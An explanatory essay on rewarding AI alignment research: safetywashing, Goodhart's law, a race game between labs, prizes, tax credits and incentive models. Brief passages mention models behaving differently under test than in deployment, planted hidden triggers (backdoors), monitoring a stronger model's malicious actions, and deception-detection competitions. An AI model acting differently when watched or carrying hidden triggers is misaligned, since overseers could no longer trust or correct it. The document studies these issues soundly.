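# Rewarding alignment research: incentive schemes, parity with capability work, and whether they are stable

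## Why safety findings are hard to reward

Alignment research, the main part of AI safety research, tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It competes for people, money and computing power with capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful or useful. Companies pay for capability research because they can sell the products. Some funders and writers have proposed making up the difference by rewarding safety results, for example with prizes and purchase commitments. But funders can only reward what they can recognise and measure, and safety findings are often hard to recognise or measure. Rewards will also change what researchers and companies do.

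### Alignment and capability research

For the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), alignment research covers how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Safe-completion training is one example. A chatbot starts refusing innocent questions if its training puts too much weight on avoiding harm, and gives away dangerous details if it puts too much weight on being helpful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that scores each answer for both safety and helpfulness during training, so the model learns to give general guidance instead of quantities or working code when the risk is severe.

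One example of capability research is inference-time scaling, in which developers let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) credits the technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Alignment work is hard to separate from capability work because people prefer capable assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on it. This is meant to align the chatbot's answers with human intent. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), RLHF was also central to the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, OpenAI's early assistants. Companies adopt it without anyone paying them to, as *AI Alignment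 Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, since it makes the product more helpful and less likely to insult customers. A prize for RLHF would probably have added little to this commercial incentive.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on safety tests track general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the model's safety scores. One of the safety tests was MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that measures how well answers match human preferences. MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with the computing power used in training, close to the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. A funder who had paid for gains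 on MT-Bench in 2024 would largely have paid for bigger models. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their models are now old, and MT-Bench measures helpfulness more than danger, so the figure is weak evidence about other safety tests, such as those for deception. They also found it hard to predict which safety tests would not correlate with capability, and they recommend that designers of new tests report the correlation.

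### Harm that did not happen

A developer can quickly show that a new model is better at mathematics by giving it fresh problems and counting the right answers. Capability scores can mislead too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, stops measuring ability once the questions leak into the training data. But a customer who buys a model to write software soon finds out whether it can do the work.

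A safety gain usually shows up as harm that did not happen. Suppose a model does serious harm in one conversation out of 100,000, and a researcher finds a way to cut the rate to one in a million. A tester who samples 1,000 conversations will see no harm from the original model 99% of the time, and none from the improved model 99.9% of the time. Even in 300,000 conversations, the original model would do serious harm only three times on average. An ordinary test therefore cannot reliably detect the tenfold improvement.

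Real testing is harder than this arithmetic implies, because models may behave differently in tests than in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment. They also report that models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Safety training may be part of the difficulty. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* argues that it lowers the probability of a harmful answer without removing the ability to produce one, so an unfamiliar prompt can bring the harmful answer back.

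### Two meanings of "interpretable"

A scheme that pays for safety depends on interpretable results, meaning safety findings that people other than the author can read, check and compare with other findings. Interpretable results in this sense are different from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network.

A researcher might report that a certain pattern of internal signals makes a model lie, and the person paying may have no good way to confirm it. Bengio and colleagues warn that current interpretability techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Other interpretability problems have answers that anyone can check. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, cites a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel planted a hidden trigger in a publicly available model and asked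 entrants to find it. A proposed trigger can be tested by seeing whether it sets off the planted behaviour.

Some results can also be checked without looking inside a network. Delaney suggests a test in which a weak supervising model must flag a stronger model's malicious actions, with a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget set in advance. But he is pessimistic about alignment science in general, because he doubts that anyone can describe a solution in enough detail to write the rules of a technical prize.

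### Who pays and who benefits

Besides being hard to verify, safety work may be a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can shut others out. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue that AI safety resembles a stable climate in this way, because a company bears the cost of its safety measures alone while the protection extends to everyone, including its competitors. Each company then has a reason to wait for others to do the work, which economists call free-riding. Bengio and colleagues add that many harms fall on third parties. For example, the harm to the victim of a fake sexual image does not appear in the accounts of the company whose system produced it.

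Safety is only partly a public good, however. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, research money and skilled people are all scarce, and that companies can keep a technique to themselves for a time. Governments may also want to keep safety techniques private when they make AI systems stronger. But the knowledge tends to spread, which weakens the motive to pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts an undersupply of exploratory safety research for this reason, and because its costs are fixed and come before any return.

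*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much companies would invest in safety without outside rewards. In the model, a provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms lose money when the language model insults a customer or gives unqualified advice, so they have a motive to invest in safety, and competition generally pushes them to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider gains only through the access fees it can negotiate. Let φ be the provider's bargaining power and ρ be how well its safety training carries over to the firms' own tasks, both between 0 and 1. If the fees are flat subscriptions and the firms still do some safety training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would be best for the industry. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of that level.

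Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies everyday errors, which some customers will pay to avoid. The case for outside rewards is stronger for harms that no customer suffers directly.

### Push funding, pull funding and parity

Push funding is money paid before the work is done, such as a grant or a salary. One example is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and brought total support to £27 million. Pull funding is money paid for a result once it exists, through a prize, a bounty or a promise to buy. A retroactive prize rewards work already done, partly so that others will expect such prizes and work towards them.

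According to Delaney, pull funding suits problems where nobody can predict who will succeed and a correct answer is easy to verify. It leaves the risk with researchers, who must cover living expenses and computing power before any payment, and it discourages competitors from sharing early results. The essay *pulling on ai safety with money* reports that institutional funders largely avoid pull funding, and argues that large prizes would attract the kind of talent that now goes into capability research.

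Parity means that a researcher gives up no pay, resources or recognition by choosing safety over capability work. The size of a prize is a poor guide to parity, because a $500,000 prize with a one-in-ten chance of winning is worth $50,000 on average, and less to anyone who cannot afford to lose. Pay is the most visible part of the comparison, but a well-paid safety researcher who lacks access to computing power or leading models still does not have parity.

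### Goodhart's law

Paying for a result requires a measure of it, and a measure tends to become less reliable once rewards depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

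Manheim and Garrabrant, whose taxonomy *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, distinguish four ways in which this happens. Applied to safety rewards, they look like this:

- Regressional: the score and the goal differ somewhat, so the entry with the highest score owes part of its lead to that difference.
- Extremal: the score tracks the goal in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. A chatbot that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer and is useless.
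- Causal: the score and the goal have moved together without one causing the other, so pushing up the score leaves the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: somebody deliberately works to beat the measure.

The adversarial case is gaming, or raising the rewarded measure without achieving what it stands for. The other three can occur even when every entrant is honest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure too much is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If the distribution is long-tailed, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible, hard optimisation can work against the goal. Larger prizes pay for a harder search for high scores, and if the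 measure is poor, that search may find the cases where score and safety are furthest apart.

### A game between two labs

Researchers work within a market of AI labs, the companies that train the leading models, and each lab's choices depend on what its rivals do. Suppose that two labs each choose between more safety and more speed, and that each starts with 3 points. A lab that chooses more safety loses 3 points through delay and lost sales. It also lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which is worth 2 points to itself and 2 points to its rival. The numbers are invented, and they give the following results:

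| | Lab B: more safety | Lab B: more speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A: more safety** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 5 |
| **Lab A: more speed** | A gets 5, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If lab B chooses safety, lab A gets 4 points if it chooses safety and 5 if it chooses speed. If B chooses speed, A gets 2 points for safety and 3 for speed. Either way, A gets one more point by choosing speed, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore choose speed and get 3 points each, although they would have gotten 4 each if both had chosen safety.

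In this game, each player chooses between racing, which means developing AI at full speed, and pacing, which means holding development back to what safety knowledge allows. The only equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing their own choice alone, is for both to race. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure in the actual market, where a lab that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. They see a similar trade-off between countries. Models of races over time reflect that actual labs choose repeatedly and can see who is ahead.

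A reward must exceed the one-point advantage of speed. If a funder gives 2 points to any lab that chooses more safety, lab A gets 6 points for safety and 5 for speed when lab B chooses safety, and 4 for safety and 3 for speed when lab B chooses speed. In the new equilibrium, both labs choose safety.

### Whether a reward scheme is stable

That calculation assumes that the funder can see which lab has really chosen safety. A scheme is stable if it still produces real safety work after researchers and labs have adapted to it.

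Labs and researchers can game the reward. Suppose that a lab's safety staff can produce a convincing safety score at no cost while the lab chooses speed. The lab then collects the 2 points anyway, speed is again worth one point more than safety, and the funder pays both labs for nothing. Something similar can happen with an individual researcher, who has to divide a working week between tasks that raise the score and tasks that reduce the risk. *pulling on ai safety with money* accepts that prize-seekers will pursue whatever the funder specifies. It proposes choosing the targets with great care, which helps only as far as somebody can specify them.

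Labs can undo the reward's effect even if every finding is sound. Suppose a funder pays outside researchers for findings worth 1 point to each lab, whichever choice the lab makes. Every number in the table rises by 1, which leaves both labs better off, at 4 points each, but they still choose speed. If the findings help a fast lab more than a careful one, by making speed less dangerous, the advantage of speed grows.

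A lab can also cut its own safety spending when somebody else supplies safety for free. In Tsoy's model, each firm targets a total amount of safety training, counts what the provider has already done, and pays only for the rest. When the provider does more, the firm does less by the same effective amount, so the total doesn't change until the firm's own spending reaches zero. A subsidy to the provider therefore adds nothing to the safety of the final product as long as the firms are still topping it up, whereas a subsidy to the firms does.

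## Proposals to reward safety results

Most proposals for rewarding safety work have not been implemented. Some would pay researchers for findings, others would pay companies that spend more on safety, and one would change how companies pay the employees who assess risk. Each needs someone who can tell real safety work from a convincing imitation, and the proposals give that job to different kinds of people.

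### Prizes with criteria written in advance

Delaney thinks philanthropists now have reasons to favour prizes for AI safety. A funder whose investments are growing fast can keep the prize money invested until somebody earns it, which he thinks could more than double what the money buys. Advanced AI systems may later help with the judging. If AI company employees endowed a prize with clear criteria and outside judges, researchers could take the money with less risk to their reputations.

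A reader's comment under his essay objects that investing the money produces a gain only if the funder expects better returns than the researchers do. If both could double their money in a year, a researcher would value £1 million today as much as £2 million a year from now, so the funder would have to offer twice as much for the same effort. Researchers with no savings may discount a distant prize even more steeply.

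The case for a prize also depends on the field. Delaney is most hopeful about compute verification, technology that lets outsiders confirm what an AI data centre is doing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for modifying data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A funder could offer a prize for a working prototype, or make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a set number of devices once they meet a specification. Delaney thinks prizes suit AI control, which aims to stop even a misaligned model from doing damage, less well than hardware but better than alignment. Some interpretability problems suit prizes, but the field moves so fast that a prize tied to one method may be irrelevant within a year. He considers AI policy a poor fit because judging it is so subjective.

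The prizes he is most confident about would therefore pay for hardware that helps enforce limits on AI, and alignment research would get little from them. For alignment, he suggests regular best-paper awards open only to researchers outside the leading companies, because cash motivates these researchers more. Judging the papers would take a lot of expert time, and he is unsure it would be worth it.

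Even a well-written prize can pull people away from more important problems, and rival teams will waste effort by repeating each other's intermediate steps. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share their work. He adds that researchers must trust the funder to stay solvent. The FTX Future Fund, which listed alignment prizes among its project ideas in 2022, closed after the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November.

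### Judging the work years later

Another comment under Delaney's essay proposes a "rolling hindsight" prize for whoever did most to make things go well in a given year. A different jury would judge that year's work in each of the following ten years, and each jury would award $10 million. The scheme covers ten years of work, so it needs 100 awards and $1 billion. Annual payouts would rise from $10 million in year 2 to $100 million in year 11, and the last award would come in year 20.

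Later juries could correct earlier ones, because a technique that looks impressive in its first year may fail on stronger models four years later, and a neglected paper may turn out to matter. Entrants would also find it harder to flatter ten juries than one. Delaney worries that entrants facing an ordinary panel will guess what the judges like and try to look good.

The comment concedes that the scheme depends entirely on choosing the juries and getting them to describe what they would count as things going well. It suggests famous jurors, or jurors who have published their views. That would give researchers something to aim at, but it would also bring back some of the guessing. Because of the wait, a researcher who discounts future money at 20% a year would value all ten prizes for one year's work at about $42 million instead of $100 million.

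Small retroactive prizes already exist. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) describes awarding $27,000 and then $48,000 for research on AI systems that accept correction. Harms was the only judge, and hopes that such prizes will become regular, predictable and large.

### Very large prizes for solving alignment

Delaney also considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, which a diverse panel of safety researchers would award only if they agreed with great confidence that someone had succeeded. He doubts this is the best approach because he expects many incremental improvements, which a single final prize would not reward.

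Supporters of a grand prize reply that it costs nothing unless somebody wins. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, disputed this in a 2022 investigation, arguing that researchers would spend time on the contest that they could have spent elsewhere, and that an unclaimed or badly defined prize could make the field look frivolous.

The investigation also estimates how much research time a prize would attract, starting from the Millennium Prizes, which have offered $1 million for each of seven mathematics problems since 2000. If people have spent about a million hours on one of the problems, the seven together have attracted perhaps 7 million hours in 20 years. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours, which would add about 5% to the 3.1 million hours that people had spent on AI safety by then. For that amount of effort, a $1 billion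 prize would cost about $5,700 per hour and a $100 million prize about $570. Rethink Priorities expects little difference in submissions between the two.

These numbers come from about 16 hours of work by a researcher with no other experience of prizes. A later note lowers the assessment because the Millennium Prizes benefit from prestige within mathematics that a new alignment prize would lack. At $570 an hour, a 2,000-hour working year costs $1.14 million, and Rethink Priorities accepts that very large salaries for alignment researchers might be a better use of the money. The case for a prize depends on reaching people whom no employer would have thought to hire.

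Under another proposal, AI companies would promise to pay for an outsider's safety idea if they used it for at least three months, in a product at or near human-level general ability, without any apparent safety problem. Three independent judges would divide a payment of at least $10 million among the companies, so five companies might owe $2 million each. The scheme relies on companies being honest, since only they know what went into their closed models. According to the proposal, companies would have little reason to cheat because the sums are tiny beside their profits and cheating would bring bad publicity. Three months without an apparent problem is also weak evidence of safety, especially when failures are rare.

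### Paying capability researchers to try

Another proposal would pay people who now build more powerful AI systems to work on alignment. A funder would give 1,000 of the most respected AI researchers $1 million each, or $1 billion in total, to spend three months on the problem, and would offer another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. Supporters expect almost everyone to fail and see this as the benefit, because researchers who had failed at the problem might take it more seriously.

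Critics doubt that failure would persuade anyone. One critic reversed the offer and imagined paying 100 alignment researchers $1 million each to prove that AI will be misaligned. An alignment researcher replied that failing would not change their mind, and predicted that capability researchers who failed under the original offer would not change theirs either. They could decide that three months was too short, or that nobody had stated the problem properly. Some might retire on the money. Their employers would also resent losing them for that long.

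The $100 million bonus raises a harder problem, because alignment researchers disagree about which ideas they have already refuted. One well-known proposal is to build an AI that stays uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as information about their wishes and lets them do it. Some critics think they have shown that this fails, but some supporters disagree. Defenders of the offer suggest widely respected judges, partial credit and a much more detailed statement of the problem. A cheaper pilot, costing at most $3.5 million, would test whether trying and failing changes anyone's mind by paying one to five researchers $500,000 each, with a $1 million bonus.

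### Builder/breaker tournaments

Judges could compare alignment ideas in a tournament without a finished definition of success. In a builder/breaker tournament, a builder proposes a way to make a safe AI system, a breaker tries to show that it would fail, and a judge moderates. Each judge watches several matches in a round, then ranks the builders and the breakers separately. Participants could write anonymously to help the judges stay impartial. The written record might later be used to train AI systems that assist with alignment.

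The ranking is only relative, however. The best builder has survived only that year's breakers, and a proposal that nobody managed to break in an argument may still fail in a real system. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, plans a competition that would use real models. Red teams would compete against blue teams on detecting deceptive reasoning or communication in language models, and blinding would require the blue teams to find deceptive behaviour they did not know about in advance. This would give the judges firmer evidence than an argument can, but only about the kinds of deception the organisers include.

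### Tax credits and other government rewards

Governments can reward companies through tax credits instead of contests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% US tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings except sensitive details, and maintain a public policy on managing risk as its models become more capable. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

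The strength of the incentive depends on details that Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* leaves unclear. In Haykel's example, a company with $1 billion in income spends $40 million on qualifying research and need not pay tax on $10 million of its income, a quarter of what it spent. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, that saves the company $2.1 million, or about 5% of its research spending. A tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

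The example also applies the rate to all $40 million, so a company that had spent $39 million the year before could earn the whole benefit by adding $1 million. Most of the subsidy would go to research it was already doing. If the credit covered only the increase, the company would get $250,000.

The Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* raises a general problem with research credits, which is that money is fungible. A company can claim the credit for work it had planned anyway and spend the savings on something else. The eight qualifying fields in the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal are broad enough to make this easy. They include data privacy and human-AI collaboration, which a company selling to businesses may need to pay for regardless.

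Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that a tax credit can change how a rich company divides its budget. His model is the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but in his account the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A credit could give such a team more influence when managers decide how to allocate new chips.

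He considers the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research the most serious objection. He replies that labs already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense, particularly given the risk to the company's reputation. This is a good answer to the worry about diverted money, but a lab can also claim the credit without an elaborate scheme, by labelling the RLHF it would do anyway as alignment research. Much therefore depends on audits, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel include in their version of the credit in *Racing to Safety*. They would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety projects.

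Arbel proposes several other rewards:

- Customers who bought certified AI services would get a tax reduction, perhaps 10%, which would also put pressure on foreign developers who sell in the United States. Nobody yet has a full set of criteria for certification. He would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.
- Companies that led on safety would get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research.
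- A company that patented a safety technique would have to license it to competitors at modest rates, so that it could earn something from the technique without keeping it to itself.
- A presidential medal would go to perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools.

He argues that companies cannot easily fake prestige, and also proposes a public leaderboard of solved safety problems. Peer recognition may well be hard to fake, but a leaderboard would be open to safetywashing, since a lab might climb it just by training a bigger model.

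### Minimum shares for safety

A government can also require companies to spend on safety. In October 2023, a group of AI researchers proposed that safety and ethics receive at least a third of AI research funding, according to Metaverse Post's *AI Companies Should Spend 30% of Their Funding on R&D in Safety*. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers in California to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the spending publicly and submit to independent verification.

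ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would tie the requirement to capability. Companies would commit a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time models reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The essay puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at 169. The share comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost.

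ptd derives the threshold by comparing the most damaging AI attack so far, put at $3 billion to $6 billion, with the Chernobyl disaster, put at $700 billion, and assuming that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The 36 points from 169 to 205 are a little over seven doublings, which would turn $3 billion to $6 billion into roughly $440 billion to $880 billion. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified, and the index measures general ability, so damage may not grow with it at that rate. ptd also calls 25% plainly inadequate compared with plans that would cap all research computing below 20%, but defends the figure as something companies might accept and governments could later tighten.

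Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety research does not make that research pay better than capability work. It also rewards spending even if nobody learns anything from it, and, like a tax credit, it gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. Independent verifiers could check for relabeling, but they would need a definition of safety research that companies could not stretch.

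Governments can also combine requirements with incentives. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments define when AI systems that automate AI research would pose severe risks. Once systems reached that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly.

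### Pay inside the companies

Companies can tie managers' pay to safety goals, and some already tie it to AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes companies that link bonuses to adopting, deploying or governing AI. Of the companies it identified, 28% treat AI as part of an executive's individual performance. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, strategic and individual goals together usually make up only 20% to 30% of a bonus plan. A safety goal would share that portion with other goals, and most of the bonus would still depend on financial results. A board could give safety more weight, but shareholders would then want to know how the board measured success.

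A more specific proposal is to pay cash to the staff who decide whether a model is safe to release. AI companies pay them largely in shares, which may lose value if the company delays a release. An evaluator who holds $2 million in shares and expects a warning to cut their value by 20% would expect to lose $400,000 by giving it.

Critics of paying evaluators in cash say that shares make a warning more credible. An evaluator who gives up $400,000 to call for a delay is probably serious, and colleagues may listen more readily to someone who shares their stake in the company. Defenders of cash reply that the company should respond to the size of the risk, ideally with actions it has agreed in advance, and that a process that depends on an evaluator's personal sacrifice is already broken. Critics can accept this and still say that real companies have broken processes. Even so, the commenter who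 made the case for shares concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash, because the effect of a conflict of interest on judgement mattered more.

Cost is a weaker objection. One 2024 estimate put the extra cash needed for a thousand technical employees at $600 million a year, but only a small fraction of them evaluate risk. Paying only evaluators more would require companies to decide exactly who counts as one, which could make it harder for people to move in and out of the role. A more radical suggestion is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then give them a large prize. That would exclude anyone without other income and tempt evaluators to accept money from people with a stake in the outcome.

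Paying evaluators in cash rather than equity does not reward them for safety findings, but it means they lose less by reporting one. It removes only part of the conflict of interest, because they still depend on the employer for their jobs.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays | For what | When | Who judges | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | Philanthropists | Verification devices that meet a specification | On delivery | A technical test | Depends on the order |
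| Rolling hindsight prize | A prize fund | Making things go well in a given year | 1 to 10 years later | Ten juries in turn | $10 million per jury, $1 billion in all |
| Grand prize | Philanthropists | Solving alignment | Once the panel agrees | Safety researchers | Perhaps billions |
| Prize from users of a technique | AI companies | A safety idea used for three months without apparent trouble | After use | Three independent judges | At least $10 million |
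| Offer to capability researchers | Philanthropists | Three months of work, plus any solution | Salary during the work, bonus after | Alignment researchers | $1 million each, plus $100 million |
| Builder/breaker tournament | Any funder | Proposals that survive attack, and good attacks | After the rounds | Judges who rank players | Not specified |
| Research tax credit | US government | Safety spending above last year's | At tax time | Treasury and tax authority | 25% of qualifying spending |
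| Credit for customers | US government | Buying certified AI services | At tax time | A certifying body | Perhaps 10% |
| Presidential medal | US government | Breakthrough safety research | Yearly | Not specified | An honour for about three organisations |
| Minimum share | AI companies | Spending on safety | Continuously | Independent verifiers | A third of research funding, or 25% of computing power |
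| Safety goals in bonuses | AI companies | Meeting a target | Usually yearly | The board | Part of the usual 20% to 30% for such goals |
| Cash for evaluators | AI companies | Assessing risk, whatever the finding | As salary | Nobody | The value of the shares it replaces |

### Criteria, number of prizes and timing

With fixed criteria, researchers know what will win and the funder avoids arguments about the result, but the criteria may not measure what the funder wants to reward. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, once looked like a good target for a small prize. Its designers had picked many of the questions because an older model, GPT-3, got them wrong, so a different model with the same faults could score better without being more truthful. An entrant could also train a model on the answers.

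A panel of judges would notice both tricks. But panels are expensive, and Rethink Priorities warns that good researchers may stay away if winning only means convincing five alignment researchers. Rethink Priorities would launch a large prize only if nearly all alignment researchers accepted the question, the intended entrants liked it, and a sceptic had tried to find fault with it.

The same investigation leans towards several prizes. Ten contests of $10 million could appeal separately to mathematicians, philosophers and machine-learning engineers, and would give cautious researchers more chances to win. They would also need ten good questions, and Rethink Priorities cites one 2022 estimate that at most five people were explicitly comparing alignment research agendas to find which mattered most.

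Paying after the work is done protects the funder from paying for failures only if the payment depends on the results. Tax credits arrive after the money is spent, but they reward a failed project as much as a successful one. Prizes reward only success, but some researchers cannot afford to wait for one. For them, Delaney suggests combining push funding, which is paid up front, with pull funding, which is paid for results. The funder would then have to choose promising people in advance, as with any other grant.

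## How a bonus shifts a researcher's effort, in theory

A funder who pays for safety findings pays only for the work that a judge can see, but the rest matters too. For example, a researcher who reports that a training method makes models more honest should also check that the result holds on other models and that the test measured honesty. Economists model this problem as a funder or employer announcing a payment rule and a worker responding to it.

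### Two tasks, one of them measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about schoolteachers. Supporters of performance pay wanted to reward teachers for their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The usual economic model could not represent this concern, because its worker had only one task and a bonus could only make them work harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, so a bonus also affects how the worker divides their attention among them.

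Suppose a safety researcher splits their effort between a measured task, such as raising a benchmark score, and an unmeasured one, checking that the improvement is sound. Call the two efforts e₁ and e₂. The funder pays a bonus b for each unit of benchmark work. The researcher also cares about the work, so a unit of either effort is worth 10 to them without any bonus. Effort becomes more tiring as it increases. The researcher therefore chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise

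b·e₁ + 10(e₁ + e₂) − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − ½·e₁·e₂

Because of the last term, more benchmark work makes each hour of checking more tiring. The researcher adds effort to each task until the burden of another unit equals its reward. For benchmark work, this happens when 10 + b = e₁ + ½e₂, and for checking when 10 = e₂ + ½e₁. Solving these gives e₁ = (20 + 4b)/3 and e₂ = (20 − 2b)/3. Each extra point of bonus adds 1⅓ units of benchmark work and removes ⅔ of a unit of checking.

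Suppose also that the funder values the work at e₁ × e₂, because a high score and careful checking are each worthless without the other.

| Bonus | Benchmark work | Checking | Total effort | Value to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 44 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 44 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the researcher does plenty of checking without one. At a bonus of 0, the next point of bonus adds 1⅓ units of benchmark work, each worth 6.7 because the researcher does 6.7 units of checking. The extra benchmark work adds about 8.9 in value, while the reduction in checking loses about 4.4. At a bonus of 2.5, the gain and the loss are both 6.7. Above that, each further point loses more value through reduced checking than it adds through benchmark work. At 10, the researcher does no checking, so the work has no value however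 high the score. Yet total effort and benchmark work both keep rising with the bonus, so a funder who looked only at the scores would think that the largest bonus had worked best.

The table ignores what the effort costs the researcher. Holmstrom and Milgrom judge a bonus by the combined gain to both sides, because the funder can adjust the fixed salary to share that gain in any way. They derive a formula for the best bonus when the funder cannot measure the second task:

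b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the funder's gains from one more unit of each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. The numerator is the value of extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator grows with the researcher's dislike of risk, r, and with the random error in the measure, σ², because the researcher must be paid extra to accept an unpredictable bonus.

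In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½. If the researcher does not mind risk, the best bonus is about 1.4, which raises the combined gain by only 3% over no bonus. If r·σ² is 1, the best bonus falls to about 1.1.

### Tasks that compete completely and tasks that help each other

These results depend on how strongly the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom most often study the case where only the total amount of effort matters to the worker. In the example, this means replacing ½·e₁·e₂ with e₁·e₂. Without a bonus, the researcher now does 10 units of work and does not mind how they are divided, so the funder can ask for 5 units on each task and get a value of 25. Any bonus, however small, moves all the effort to the benchmark, and the value falls to zero.

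Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed salary is best in this kind of case, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They use this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder in a hurry might neglect details that the homeowner cannot judge. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the buyer can specify and monitor quality.

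Work on one task can also make the other easier. A researcher who writes clean code to run a benchmark may find the result easier to check. If the last term in the example is +½·e₁·e₂ instead of −½·e₁·e₂, the researcher does 20 units of each task without a bonus, and a bonus of 2.5 raises benchmark work to 23.3 and checking to 21.7. A contest that requires entrants to submit working code and complete records might make the two tasks complement each other in this way.

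### Rewarding the checking

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that paying only for correct results is a very expensive way for a funder to reward checking when errors are rare. In its model, a person reviews the output of an AI system that is wrong with probability p, and is paid according to the accuracy of the final answer. To keep the person checking, the payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

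For example, suppose that checking a result takes effort the reviewer values at $50 and catches half of all errors. If 20% of results are wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 10 percentage points, so the reward for a correct result must be at least $500 to make checking worthwhile. If only 1% are wrong, checking raises the chance by half a point, and the reward must be at least $10,000. The funder would pay that sum for nearly every result, including correct results that nobody had checked. Planting known errors among the results would raise the expected reward for checking, but somebody would have to create convincing errors.

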